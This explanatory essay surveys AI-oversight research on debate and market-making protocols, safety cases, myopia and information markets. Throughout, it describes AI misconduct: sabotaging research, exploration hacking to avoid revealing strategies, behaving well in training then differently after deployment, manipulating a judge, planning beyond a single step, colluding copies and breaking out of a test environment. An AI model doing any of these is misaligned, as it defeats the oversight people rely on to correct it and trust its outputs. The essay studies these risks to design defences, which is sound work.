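Real debaters' limited computing power matters in practice. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described debates between people in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody knows its factors. A quick test shows that it has factors without revealing what they are. Suppose Alice claims that it has none. She picks a number X and says that there is no factor below X and no factor above X. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he can't reliably say which unless he can factor the number. If he guesses, Alice splits that range too. After many rounds, the range left for the judge is small and almost certainly contains no factor,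 so Alice wins.

Requiring the critic to name the flaw doesn't help, because a dishonest critic can make the same complaint about an honest proof. Alice can say that some step in Bob's proof must be wrong, though she can't tell which. The judge then has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists it contains a flaw. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. To tell them apart, the judge would have to check so many steps that the debate would save no work.

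Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, since Bob could explain that factoring is known to be hard, so his failure to find the factor proves little. They worried more about arguments over physics problems, which debaters could build from a general recipe. To defend a doubtful answer, Alice picks a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the subclaim supports her answer, then repeats the process. If her answer is wrong, about five of every ten such subclaims will be false, but neither debater knows which five, and Alice can build on all ten.

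The kind of scoring rule that markets use does fix a simpler problem, exaggerated confidence. Suppose the honest probability of some claim is 98% and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer, the exaggeration wins 98% of the time. Under the logarithmic score, the honest report has an expected score of −0.098 and the exaggeration −0.184, because the rule penalizes the exaggeration so heavily in the 2% of cases where the claim is false.

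If a debater can't find the flaw in an opponent's argument, no scoring rule will help. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a false version of it. This can happen because the argument is short or because it would stay correct unless many of its steps were wrong. In complexity terms, limiting debaters to quick computation shrinks the set of questions the judge can decide from PSPACE to a much smaller class called MA. These are roughly the questions whose answers have a complete proof short enough for the judge to check. An expert's judgement from long experience often has no such proof, even when it is right.

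### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debate protocols designed to do as well as possible within this limit. The honest model needs little more computation to win than to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however hard the problem is. For a model that drafts contracts, a human rater would see the same small number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand. The results extend to judges whose answers vary at random, and the main theorem for that case has a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs.

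Doubly-efficient debate saves work only for the human. Alice has to write out a complete argument in steps that a human could judge. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that submits a large change to a piece of software. The model would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Doubly-efficient debate thus gives up the original idea that debaters would zoom in on the disputed part and leave the rest unwritten.

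### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *prover-estimator debate* to keep the zooming in without letting Alice hide an error where nobody could find it. Bob only has to say how likely each step is to be true, and no longer has to locate the flaw.

Alice gives her answer, and Bob states a probability for it. Alice then breaks the question into subclaims, and Bob estimates their probabilities and how they depend on one another. Alice says whether his earlier estimate was too high, too low or about right. She gains if his new estimates show that she was right about the direction, and loses if they show the opposite. She then picks one subclaim, and the process repeats until the question is simple enough for a human to judge. The possible reward grows at each level, so the last round, where human judgement replaces Bob's estimates, counts the most.

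Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into ten steps, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one step is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each step a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so his estimates are consistent with the whole claim being false. Alice now has to find a step where his estimate is wrong. If she picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, which averages zero. Hiding the flaw doesn't help her because she can't locate it either.

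This puts honest provers at a disadvantage. Suppose Alice makes an argument with ten steps, all of them true. Bob could dishonestly give each step a 95% chance of being true and say that half the time exactly one of them fails. The conclusion then looks only 50% likely, although he has understated each step by just five points. Alice can challenge only one of these small lies at a time, so she can't easily recover what she lost when Bob understated the conclusion by 50 points.

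Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has ρ = 10. They contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds do. That claim has ρ = 4, because overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies.

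Under this condition they prove that an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim can win against any Bob. They also prove that an honest Bob, using computation comparable to Alice's, can keep a dishonest Alice's average winnings low even when her argument is unstable. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects Alice's claim even when it is true, which they regard as erring on the side of safety. The current version (July 2026) corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability wrongly.

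With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, the proof guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only 1/256, while the last round alone can give a reward of up to 1. Training would have to detect that small advantage among a lot of noise. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level, because he has to keep track of every combination of answers. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. A trained model might do far better than these bounds, but the proof doesn't guarantee that oversight will take little computation when an argument has many subclaims at each level.

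### Arguments that survive a few errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers must imply the claim under a rule agreed beforehand, such as a majority vote. Bob can then either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random and continue the debate there. A human checks the last subclaim.

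Suppose a research model outputs the claim that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject support it. There are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, support it. If a majority don't, at most 49 do, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that she lied about it is at least 17/66, or about 26%. When Alice claims two thirds of any number of papers, the chance is at least (2/3 − 1/2)/(2/3) = 1/4.

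If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, one lie is enough to make the claim false. A random check might then have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the lie, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure. Under the protocol, Alice loses once Bob points out that her claim depends on a single paper, so he doesn't have to check them all.

The formal measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity, is equivalent to the ρ in prover-estimator debate. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims. In the two-thirds example, it takes at least 17 errors to overturn the majority, so each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. In the other example, every paper needs a weight of 1, and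 ρ is 50.

These weights also tell Bob how to sample. If Alice's claim is false but follows from her answers, some of those answers must be false, and correcting them would overturn the conclusion. The false answers therefore have a total weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. If Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weight, he lands on a false one with a chance of at least 1/ρ. The same is true at the next level down. After d levels, the chance that the human is looking at a false statement is at least

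(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = 1/ρ^d.

One debate will usually miss the lie, so Bob repeats the debate. The chance of missing the lie N times in a row is at most (1 − 1/ρ^d)^N, which is about 37% after ρ^d debates and 1% after 4.6 times as many. Li and colleagues put the number of debates needed in general at ρ^d times the logarithm of the question's length, so that the chance of a miss shrinks as questions get longer. The table shows the results when ρ is 4 and every claim rests on 99 subclaims.

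| Levels | Chance that one debate exposes a lie | Debates needed for a 99% chance | Statements at the bottom of the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 17 | 99 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 72 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 293 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 4,714 | about 9.5 billion |

This saves a lot of checking, but each debate ends with a human judgement, and thousands of judgements is still a lot for one question. A cleverer protocol of the same kind can't do much better. Li and colleagues prove that if an argument's best breakdown has d levels and sensitivity ρ at every step, any protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions needs on the order of ρ^d questions. With three levels and ρ = 4, Bob and the judge would have to ask at least 52 questions between them to be right 90% of the time.

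The new protocol also gives a stronger game-theoretic guarantee. Following the rules honestly is a dominant strategy for both players, so it works whatever the opponent does. Bob calculates the weights and samples in the same way against every Alice. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other replies to it. For every dishonest Alice, Bob has a strategy that limits her payoff, but it may depend on which Alice he faces, and the proof constructs it through repeated play against an Alice whose strategy stays fixed.

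In rock-paper-scissors, every choice has a reply that beats it, so players who keep adapting can chase each other in circles. Two models that learn at the same time could do the same. By the time Bob has learned to beat one dishonest strategy, Alice may have moved to another. A dominant strategy works best whatever Alice does, so Bob never has to unlearn it. Li and colleagues' guarantee also holds for each individual question, whereas the older one holds on average and allows errors on a small fraction of questions, which could be the dangerous ones.

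It is unclear how much of this is still debate, since Bob doesn't need to know whether any of Alice's subclaims is true, and an ordinary program could do his job without being rewarded for winning. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) drops the opponent and gives protocols with a single prover. According to Li and colleagues, these work if the computation would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgements, or if those judgements have a special algebraic structure. The first condition, robustness, is a special case of low sensitivity. The theory therefore makes exact what Barnes and Christiano said in 2020, that we can trust arguments in which random checks would find the flaws. Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob's intelligence could take debate beyond this barrier, as was originally hoped.

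### How much the judge has to read

If Bob can always find the error, the judge has very little to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) a judge must read, across the question and the transcript, to reach the right verdict.

Cross-examination reduces the number of bits the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob means, then that step's result and its two inputs. If the computation has s steps, naming one takes log₂ s bits, and the result and inputs add 3 more, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits in all. For a computation of a million steps, this is 23 bits.

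The same trick works on the judge's own reasoning. Alice writes out how the judge would evaluate a long debate, Bob points to a mistake in it, and the judge checks only that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for essentially every question debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They also show that the judge can't do much better, since any question whose answer depends on all n of its bits requires reading at least about log₂ n. Their headline figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit question is this lower bound. If checking the debate took a trillion steps, the upper bound would still be only 43 bits.

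The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the obfuscated arguments problem doesn't arise. Alice may also have to write a transcript far longer than the part anyone reads. A verdict that rests on 23 bits can flip if the judge misreads one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' open problems include debaters with limited computing power and judges that are language models.

### When the judge is sometimes wrong

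Judge errors are also a problem for the sensitivity-based protocol. Suppose an honest Alice goes through the 293 debates in the table, and the human misjudges 1% of the final statements at random. If a single loss convicts her of lying, she has about a 95% chance of being wrongly convicted. Bob could instead count her losses, since an honest Alice would lose about 1% of the debates and a liar at least 2.5%, but telling these rates apart would take more debates. More debates won't help if the human makes the same mistake every time.

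A further problem is that debaters in training have to learn what the judge will accept. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that earlier work mostly assumed the debaters already knew this. In their model, questions arrive one after another. A Proposer answers each question, a Responder argues against the answer, and both see the judge's verdict but never the correct answer. The debaters know only a set of rules that the judge might be following. A mistake is a wrong answer by the Proposer, whatever the verdict.

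Let d now be the number of mistakes that the best learner can't avoid when every verdict is right. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some sets of possible rules, k wrong verdicts can force on the order of dk mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus some smaller terms. Suppose d = 10 and the judge gets 1,000 out of 100,000 debates wrong. An ordinary learner's error rate would be near 1%, while a debate learner's could be around 10%. A good learner makes at most 16dk mistakes on average, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, but here that limit is 160,000, more than the number of debates, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

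In one of their examples, the right answer is either always yes or always no, and the judge's rule favours it for three of the four possible pairs of arguments on each question. If the verdicts are reliable, cooperating debaters can expect fewer than nine mistakes, however long the debates go on. If an average of k verdicts are corrupted, the expected number of mistakes is at least 1.5k, whatever strategy the debaters use.

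These are worst cases, and nobody knows whether human judges resemble them. But the cause of the damage looks general. A model that receives only verdicts has no independent way to detect a wrong one, and a wrong estimate of what convinces the judge can affect its answers to many later questions.

Lechner and colleagues also question whether the debaters should be opponents. A Responder facing an answer that can't be refuted loses whatever it says, so in the worst case it loses every round. If the Responder tries only to minimise its worst-case losses, every strategy is equally good, including agreeing with everything. In one example this leaves the Proposer with a one in four chance of being wrong forever. Counting only the losses that the Responder could have avoided fixes this, and reduces the expected number of mistakes to at most 1.5.

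Even then, opponents can do worse than cooperating debaters. In another example, opponents who each play optimally answer half of the questions wrongly in the worst case, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. But the example shows only that optimal opponents may fail to learn. The debaters have to learn the answer to just one question, and the judge's verdict reveals it the first time they ask. The Proposer could lose half its debates on other questions anyway, so it can keep guessing on this one without making its worst case any worse. A Proposer that remembered the verdict would also be playing optimally, and would make hardly any mistakes.

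Cooperation would also be hard to arrange. The cooperating debaters in the model share the aim of getting the answers right, but debate is meant to supervise AI systems that might not have this aim. A developer couldn't reward debaters for correct answers, because nobody in the setup sees which answers are correct.

### What a developer would still have to show

A theorem about a game doesn't show that a particular model is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would need. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this one, a company internally uses a model that is somewhat better than people at AI research and might sabotage the work, for instance by producing false results. The developer would have to defend four claims: that training has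 brought the model close to the best possible play, that a model playing this well is almost always correct, that it will remain almost always correct in use, and that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

The obstacle to the first claim is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying some strategies so that training can't reinforce them. A debater might never use a decisive counterargument because it doesn't want people to know about it. Its reward would level off, and training would look complete. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to get robust guarantees and call this a major gap.

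For the second claim, the developer would have to rule out obfuscated arguments. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which was unpublished at the time and whose main theorem later needed the correction described above. The sketch also needs most useful arguments to be stable, and Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence of this blank. Some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which project is promising, may be impossible to defend step by step. A dishonest debater might also use the same word in different senses in different branches. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination.

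The developer would also have to show that the human verdicts are good enough, and that a model trained to imitate the judges doesn't distort them. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be among the hardest parts. They worry mainly about systematic errors and say random ones should cancel out during training. Lechner and colleagues' later results give a reason to doubt this, since even randomly corrupted verdicts can cause more mistakes than there were bad verdicts.

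To support the third claim, the company would keep training the model during deployment on debates about its answers and actions. This addresses the risk that the model behaves well in training but differently afterwards, but only if the company can tolerate the errors that occur before each update.

That makes the fourth claim essential. In the sketch, the model works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours, on a task that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. Another version of the model then debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate. Since no one can tell which errors the judges would miss, Buhl and colleagues assume that each missed error does as much harm as it could.

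They conclude that nobody can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the wider effort for borrowing the name "safety case" from industries that use the method differently. Engineers in those industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI researchers have tended to write them to justify a system that already exists. A developer who began with the four claims could at least discover before training that it had no way to test for exploration hacking. It would still need a reason to act, such as a regulator who refused permission without a complete case.

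The sketch covers only internal use, in a setting chosen so that a few errors do little damage. If even a handful of bad actions by a publicly released model could cause serious harm before anyone retrains it, the developer would have to show that the model won't behave differently on the rare occasions that matter most. Buhl and colleagues offer some early ideas for showing this but expect the argument to be much harder to defend.

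## Market-making: rewarding a model for predicting the judge

In market-making, the judge only has to state an opinion after the arguments end, rather than pick a winner as in debate. The trainers reward a model for having predicted that opinion. Hubinger expected this to lead to much the same answers as debate, but he was drawn to it because it might be easier to check that the models weren't planning ahead.

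### The procedure

*AI safety via market making* describes two models, which can be called the predictor and the adversary, and a human judge. For a yes-or-no question, training works like this:

1. The predictor states a probability that the judge will end up saying yes.
2. The adversary sees this estimate and writes whatever argument it expects to move the predictor furthest, in either direction.
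3. The predictor reads the argument and gives a new estimate. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the estimates stop changing or the rounds run out.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

If pₜ is the predictor's estimate at step t and h is the judge's final opinion, the rewards for that step can be written as

predictor: h ln pₜ + (1 − h) ln(1 − pₜ)

adversary: |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|.

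The predictor's reward is the expected logarithmic score from forecasting theory, with the judge's opinion in place of the true probability.

Suppose the question is whether a program contains a back door, and the predictor starts at 10%. The adversary points out that the program contacts an unfamiliar server, and the predictor jumps to 60%, which earns the adversary 50 points. The adversary then shows that the server belongs to the company's own update service, and the predictor falls to 15%, which earns the adversary another 45 points. No further argument moves the predictor, so the judge reads both arguments and settles on 12%. The 60% estimate scores −0.87, compared with −0.37 for the opening estimate. After enough questions like this one, the predictor should learn to anticipate the innocent explanation and stay near 12% throughout, which leaves the adversary with nothing to earn.

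After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary. Hubinger doubted that the adversary would be very useful, because the predictor keeps learning to anticipate its arguments, which changes what the adversary is rewarded for. The predictor should be able to report what the judge would think after hearing every relevant argument, without anyone having to make them. For open-ended questions, it predicts the text of the judge's answer instead of a probability, so it can write answers as well as rate them.

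The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) treats market-making as a variant of debate. Hubinger saw one advantage over debate, which is that the adversary may argue for any position that would change the prediction, while two debaters show the judge the best case for two positions.

### Rewarding one step at a time

The method resembles Katja Grace's older idea of getting the truth out of a liar by paying them whenever their information changes your mind. Paul Christiano concluded that it wouldn't work, because a liar who thinks ahead would split the information into tiny pieces to collect more money.

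Hubinger's answer was to require both models to be *myopic*, meaning that each pursues only the reward for its current step. Suppose the predictor is at 50% and the adversary has evidence that would take it to 90%. A non-myopic adversary might first push the predictor down to 20% with a misleading argument, then produce the evidence, for 30 + 70 = 100 points. A myopic one produces the evidence immediately, because that earns 40 points in the current step, while the misleading argument would earn 30.

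Hubinger counted this requirement as an advantage. Debate needs a weaker kind of myopia, in which a debater may plan within a debate but must not care about anything after it. A debater who did care might behave well during training to get deployed, and then stop. Once a model plans several moves ahead, it is hard to tell whether it stops planning at the end of the debate. In market-making, any planning beyond the current step is a warning sign, so an inspector only has to detect such planning, without working out how far ahead it goes. He suspected that this would be considerably easier, but he had no experiment to support this.

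Rewarding each step separately doesn't guarantee myopia either; it only avoids giving the model a reason to plan. Hubinger therefore added a term to each model's reward based on how myopic the judge thinks that model is. The judge would decide this with help from the predictor and from tools for reading a model's internal workings. The predictor would be helping to check itself, and the quality of the tools would limit how reliable the check could be.

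Forecasting doesn't automatically make the predictor myopic either. As in the hospital example, the predictor could get a higher reward by influencing what it forecasts, in this case by making the judge easier to predict. Hubinger wanted a predictor that forecasts as if its own answer had no effect.

To discourage lies, he borrowed cross-examination from debate. Each argument comes with a copy of the adversary, saved when it wrote the argument. In later rounds, the adversary can question the copy, look for contradictions and inspect its internal state. A myopic adversary has no reason to protect its earlier lies. If a lie has moved the predictor from 30% to 80%, exposing it should bring the predictor back to 30%, which earns the adversary another 50 points.

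At first this rewards the adversary twice, once for lying and once for admitting it. The adversary is deterred from lying only once the predictor has learned that lies get caught and stops changing its prediction in response to them. If some kinds of lie are never caught, the adversary still gains from telling them. Cross-examination also does nothing to keep the predictor honest, and the predictor is the model people would use.

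### NP, PSPACE and the sum of a list

A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that market-making requires too much of the judge, who has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments alone rather than recognise the better of two arguments, as in debate. In complexity-theory terms, this requirement limits market-making to NP, the class of questions whose answers are easy to check once found, whereas debate reaches PSPACE.

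The commenter's example was adding up N numbers when the judge can add only two at a time. In a debate about 1,024 numbers, ten rounds of halving would narrow the dispute to a single number, as in the prime-counting example. The market-making judge can't use this shortcut, because nobody is obliged to attack a false claim about half the list, so the judge has no reason to believe any such claim. The adversary would have to go through all 1,023 additions.

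Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers. The judge should listen to only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list with one number in it is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is z, because the predictor says that the first half comes to x and the second half to y, and x + y = z.

When the task is to add up the list 3, 5, 2, 7, the predictor has to be right about each single number, because otherwise the adversary could correct it with the first argument. If the predictor then says that 3 and 5 make 9, the adversary can cite the predictor's answers for 3 and for 5, and the judge will accept 8. The same correction works for 2 and 7, and then for the whole list, where 8 + 9 = 17. A predictor that the adversary can't exploit must be right about every list, and the judge never has to read more than one argument.

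He generalised this in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), where the judge checks one step of a computer program and trusts the predictor about what happens afterwards. When the program is one step from stopping, the judge can see the answer, so the predictor has to be right. That makes it right two steps from stopping, then three, and so on. For programs that use a lot of memory, the proof lets the models use *pointers*, short references to texts too long for the judge to read.

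Hubinger's updated ranking, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), puts market-making above ordinary debate:

| Method | Class | Questions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE | Those a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory |
| Market-making | EXP | Those a computer can settle in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Those whose answers a computer can check in exponential time |
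| Market-making with pointers | R | Any that some program is certain to settle eventually |

These are lower bounds, so any of the methods might do better. Each result shows that the judge has *some* strategy under which a perfectly trained model would always be right, but the judge might not think of that strategy or be able to verify the answers.

A commenter on the complexity post argued that the results are irrelevant to safety because nobody can build a machine that plays these games perfectly, so a proof about perfect play has no bearing on the models that people will train. Another replied that knowing where training is heading is still useful, and that the complexity classes are only an analogy, since a person can solve a tiny instance of a problem that is hard in general but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which counts as easy.

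### Circular arguments and coins

The list trick works only if the judge trusts the predictor on questions the judge can't check. Early in training, many of those answers will be wrong, and the adversary can cite them anyway. If the predictor got 1% of additions wrong, independently and without correction, it would get the total of 1,024 numbers right about once in 29,000 tries. The rest of the time, the judge would reward it for matching a wrong total.

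One defender expected accuracy to "creep up" from short lists to long ones, because a judge who knows that the predictor learns short lists first will prefer arguments based on them. This seems plausible for arithmetic, but for a question like whether a company's safety plan is adequate, it isn't obvious which smaller questions the predictor should learn first.

Without an agreed order, arguments can be circular. The commenter imagined a predictor that treats both 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8 as true. Each false equation follows from the other by valid algebra. If the equations were much longer, a judge could check that step without being able to check either equation. In debate, the opponent can point out a loop if it fits in the transcript. Hubinger thought that a judge could in principle avoid loops for anything a computer can work out. The commenter answered that no real judge would manage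 it, though in practice some other argument might always break the loop.

An adversary might also find a new way to mislead the judge whenever the predictor is right. Suppose 100 numbers add up to about 1,000. The adversary says that it picked two at random, got 20 and 30, and so estimates the total at 2,500, when it actually picked two of the largest. If this shifts the judge even slightly, the adversary gains by saying it. Hubinger replied that the gain disappears if a later argument would correct the judge, because the predictor will anticipate the correction and keep its prediction unchanged. The commenter pointed out that this requires all the corrections to fit into the transcript.

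In the commenter's last example, there are 1,000 coins on a table, 520 of them heads, and the models can see them all. The judge sees only the coins that the adversary reveals, and estimates the number of heads as those seen so far plus half of the unseen coins. That estimate starts at 500, and each revealed coin moves it up or down by 0.5. If there is time to reveal only ten coins, the final estimate must be between 495 and 505, so a predictor that reported the true figure of 520 would be penalized.

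The adversary also has no incentive to let the predictor's estimate settle. If the adversary always revealed heads, the predictor would learn to predict 505 immediately, and the adversary would earn nothing. Picking coins at random earns the adversary about half a point per coin, because the predictor can't predict the next one. The adversary earns nothing in Hubinger's intended end state, so some randomness always earns it more.

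Hubinger objected that this adversary isn't myopic in his sense, because it benefits from what the predictor has learned to expect of it. A myopic adversary would take the predictor as it is and choose the best argument now. When asked how to train such a model, he suggested the same inspection tools as before and said it was "still pretty unknown" whether they would work. The commenter guessed that the predictor in the coin example would never converge on the truth, even with unlimited data, and talked about writing simple code to find out.

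The two sides were partly discussing different judges. The result about R assumes a judge who has found the ideal rule for which arguments to accept. The judge with the coins uses a sensible rule of thumb, which is probably closer to how a human reviewer would behave. A better rule exists for the coins too, but as the commenter said, we can't expect judges to find one for every question.

### When the judge's mind stops changing

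As Hubinger acknowledged, a predictor that settles and predicts the judge perfectly can still give a wrong answer. Some false argument might convince people more than any true one, even after they have heard every reply, and the prediction would then be stable but wrong. For example, if reviewers can't follow the evidence that a model is dangerous, the predictor should learn to predict that they will call it safe.

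The judge might also stop changing its mind for bad reasons. A commenter described an opening argument that manipulates the judge into giving an extreme answer and ignoring all later arguments. The estimates then converge immediately, and the adversary gets the largest possible reward. Debate is vulnerable to the same attack.

Other questions take longer to settle than anyone can wait. One commenter asked what would have happened if someone had asked an educated person in 1690, "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" People still haven't settled that question after centuries of argument. If training always stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor would learn to report whatever the judge believed at that point, which might depend mostly on the judge's background and temperament. Hubinger intended to stop only when the estimates converged, but he couldn't say what a predictor would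 do with a question that needed more time than any it saw in training. He guessed that the model would be deceptive if people simply scaled up the methods of 2020.

### Paying for information that survives a correction

The adversary's reward depends on how far it moves the predictor, not on how far it moves the judge. This matters because rewarding people directly for influence encourages them to leave out information, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) show in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*.

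In their example, a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening, and a seller knows two relevant facts. The first alone would raise the buyer's estimate to 40%, but both together would raise it only to 20%. For instance, the event might be a serious incident, the first fact that a model broke out of its test environment, and the second that the engineers had set up the environment wrongly. If the buyer pays for the expected improvement in their logarithmic score, judged by what they know when they pay, they would value the first fact alone at 0.31 points and both together at 0.04, so the seller earns more by not mentioning the engineers' mistake.

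Letting the buyer look before paying doesn't help, because the buyer still doesn't know what is missing. In an earlier scheme, the Information Bazaar, a language model acts as the buyer's assistant, inspecting the information and deciding whether to buy it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh let this assistant also buy information on the market about whether the first offer is any good. It can send a second assistant to check those new offers, and so on down to a fixed depth.

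The assistants have to pass on the information they buy. Suppose a buyer is choosing a meal. One seller says that raw legumes are toxic, and another says that rice is unhealthy. The assistant consults a third seller about these two offers and learns that boiling removes the toxins. If the assistant uses this last fact only to choose between the offers and then forgets it, the buyer eats rice. With all three facts, the buyer would boil the legumes.

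They prove that, before knowing what will be on offer, a buyer can expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that bases decisions only on the information the buyer has paid for and the offers being inspected. The proof assumes a perfectly rational buyer who shares the sellers' starting beliefs, and it doesn't show that the buyer makes the best decision given everything the sellers know. They have built a working server for such a market and suggest using it for product inspections, where private laboratories would sell their findings to people deciding whether to buy the product. A developer could then lose a sale because of a bad report, which never happens with market-making inside a training run.

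For training, they propose a different mechanism that extends market-making beyond yes-or-no forecasts. Copies of one model take turns to add information, and any copy may stay silent. At the end, the judge works out how much each contribution improved the decision, *using everything that came later*. If the information costs nothing to produce, the incident example gives these rewards:

| First copy reveals | Second copy reveals | First copy's reward | Second copy's reward |
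|---|---|---|---|
| The breakout only | The engineers' mistake | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both facts | Nothing | 0.04 | 0 |

The first copy now loses by leaving out the correction, because another copy can earn a reward by supplying it. The number of copies has to be open-ended, since a fixed group could collude to raise its total reward. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that in equilibrium, the first copy gives information that no later copy can earn a reward by challenging, and the others stay silent. The first copy chooses whichever such information looks most valuable to a judge who has seen nothing else.

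They concede that this may not be the best information the model has. Suppose option 1 is better than option 0 by one unit of value. An easily produced argument shows this, but another seems to refute it. A third argument would refute the second, but producing it takes effort equivalent to 100 units. The first copy won't make the true argument, because defending it takes far more effort than the decision is worth. A real warning about a model could fail in the same way if a reassuring reply takes an afternoon to write and months of testing to rebut. They hope to prove that the loss can never exceed this "cost of defence", but haven't yet.

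### Language models as traders

Hubinger thought that experiments would be valuable and proposed testing the hypothesis that training makes the predictor better than the original language model at predicting what a person will think after hearing the relevant arguments. The experiments so far have tested something easier. Holmes, in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024), used a small notebook to show that openly available models could fill the roles in the method. He left out the training step and didn't claim to have evaluated the method.

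*From Competition to Coordination*, published in November 2025, tests 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. Each model plays both the predictor (here called the market maker) and the trader who argues with it. The market maker gives an answer, a reason and a number between 0 and 1. The trader then writes one sentence to move that number as far as possible, and is told not to make anything up. They continue until the market maker's last three numbers are within 0.2 of each other, or until it has answered ten times. The researchers compare the accuracy of its first and last answers on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) and moral judgement (two parts of ETHICS).

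The average changes, in percentage points, were:

| Family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.74 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.77 | −1.00 |
| Qwen | 6.08 | 6.05 | 6.67 | 6.05 | 9.99 |
| Llama | 5.00 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 0.66 | −0.86 |

The headline gain of "up to 10%" is Qwen's average on the justice questions. Outside the Qwen family, accuracy fell in 20 of the 45 combinations of model and question set. Llama's average gain on TruthfulQA comes mostly from one model, which gained 17 points while the other three averaged about 1. The paper also reports that market-making beat debate by up to 8% in absolute accuracy, but doesn't break this figure down by model. It notes that debate sometimes produced larger relative gains.

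The comparison with the first answer can't show that the market structure caused the gains, because the market maker gets up to ten attempts and the study has no control in which a model reconsiders its answer several times without a trader. The stopping rule is also loose. A model that wavers between 0.45 and 0.60 counts as settled, even though its answer changes from no to yes.

More importantly, no human judge took part, and nobody trained or rewarded the models. The market maker is asked what is true, not what a judge will conclude. The results therefore bear on whether objections help a model correct itself, but leave open whether Hubinger's rewards would make a model honest. In one sample prompt, the market maker correctly gives a probability of 0 that washing dishes with dishwashing liquid is immoral. A trained adversary would be rewarded for moving that number, which it could do only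 by arguing that the practice is immoral.

Models don't seem to be myopic by default, either. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), three language models with private information trade for six rounds in a market that uses Hanson's logarithmic rule. In one sample of reasoning, a model predicts that the others will learn from the price but writes that "my information advantage should persist through the remaining rounds". One remark is weak evidence, but it shows the kind of planning that Hubinger's inspectors would have to find and remove.

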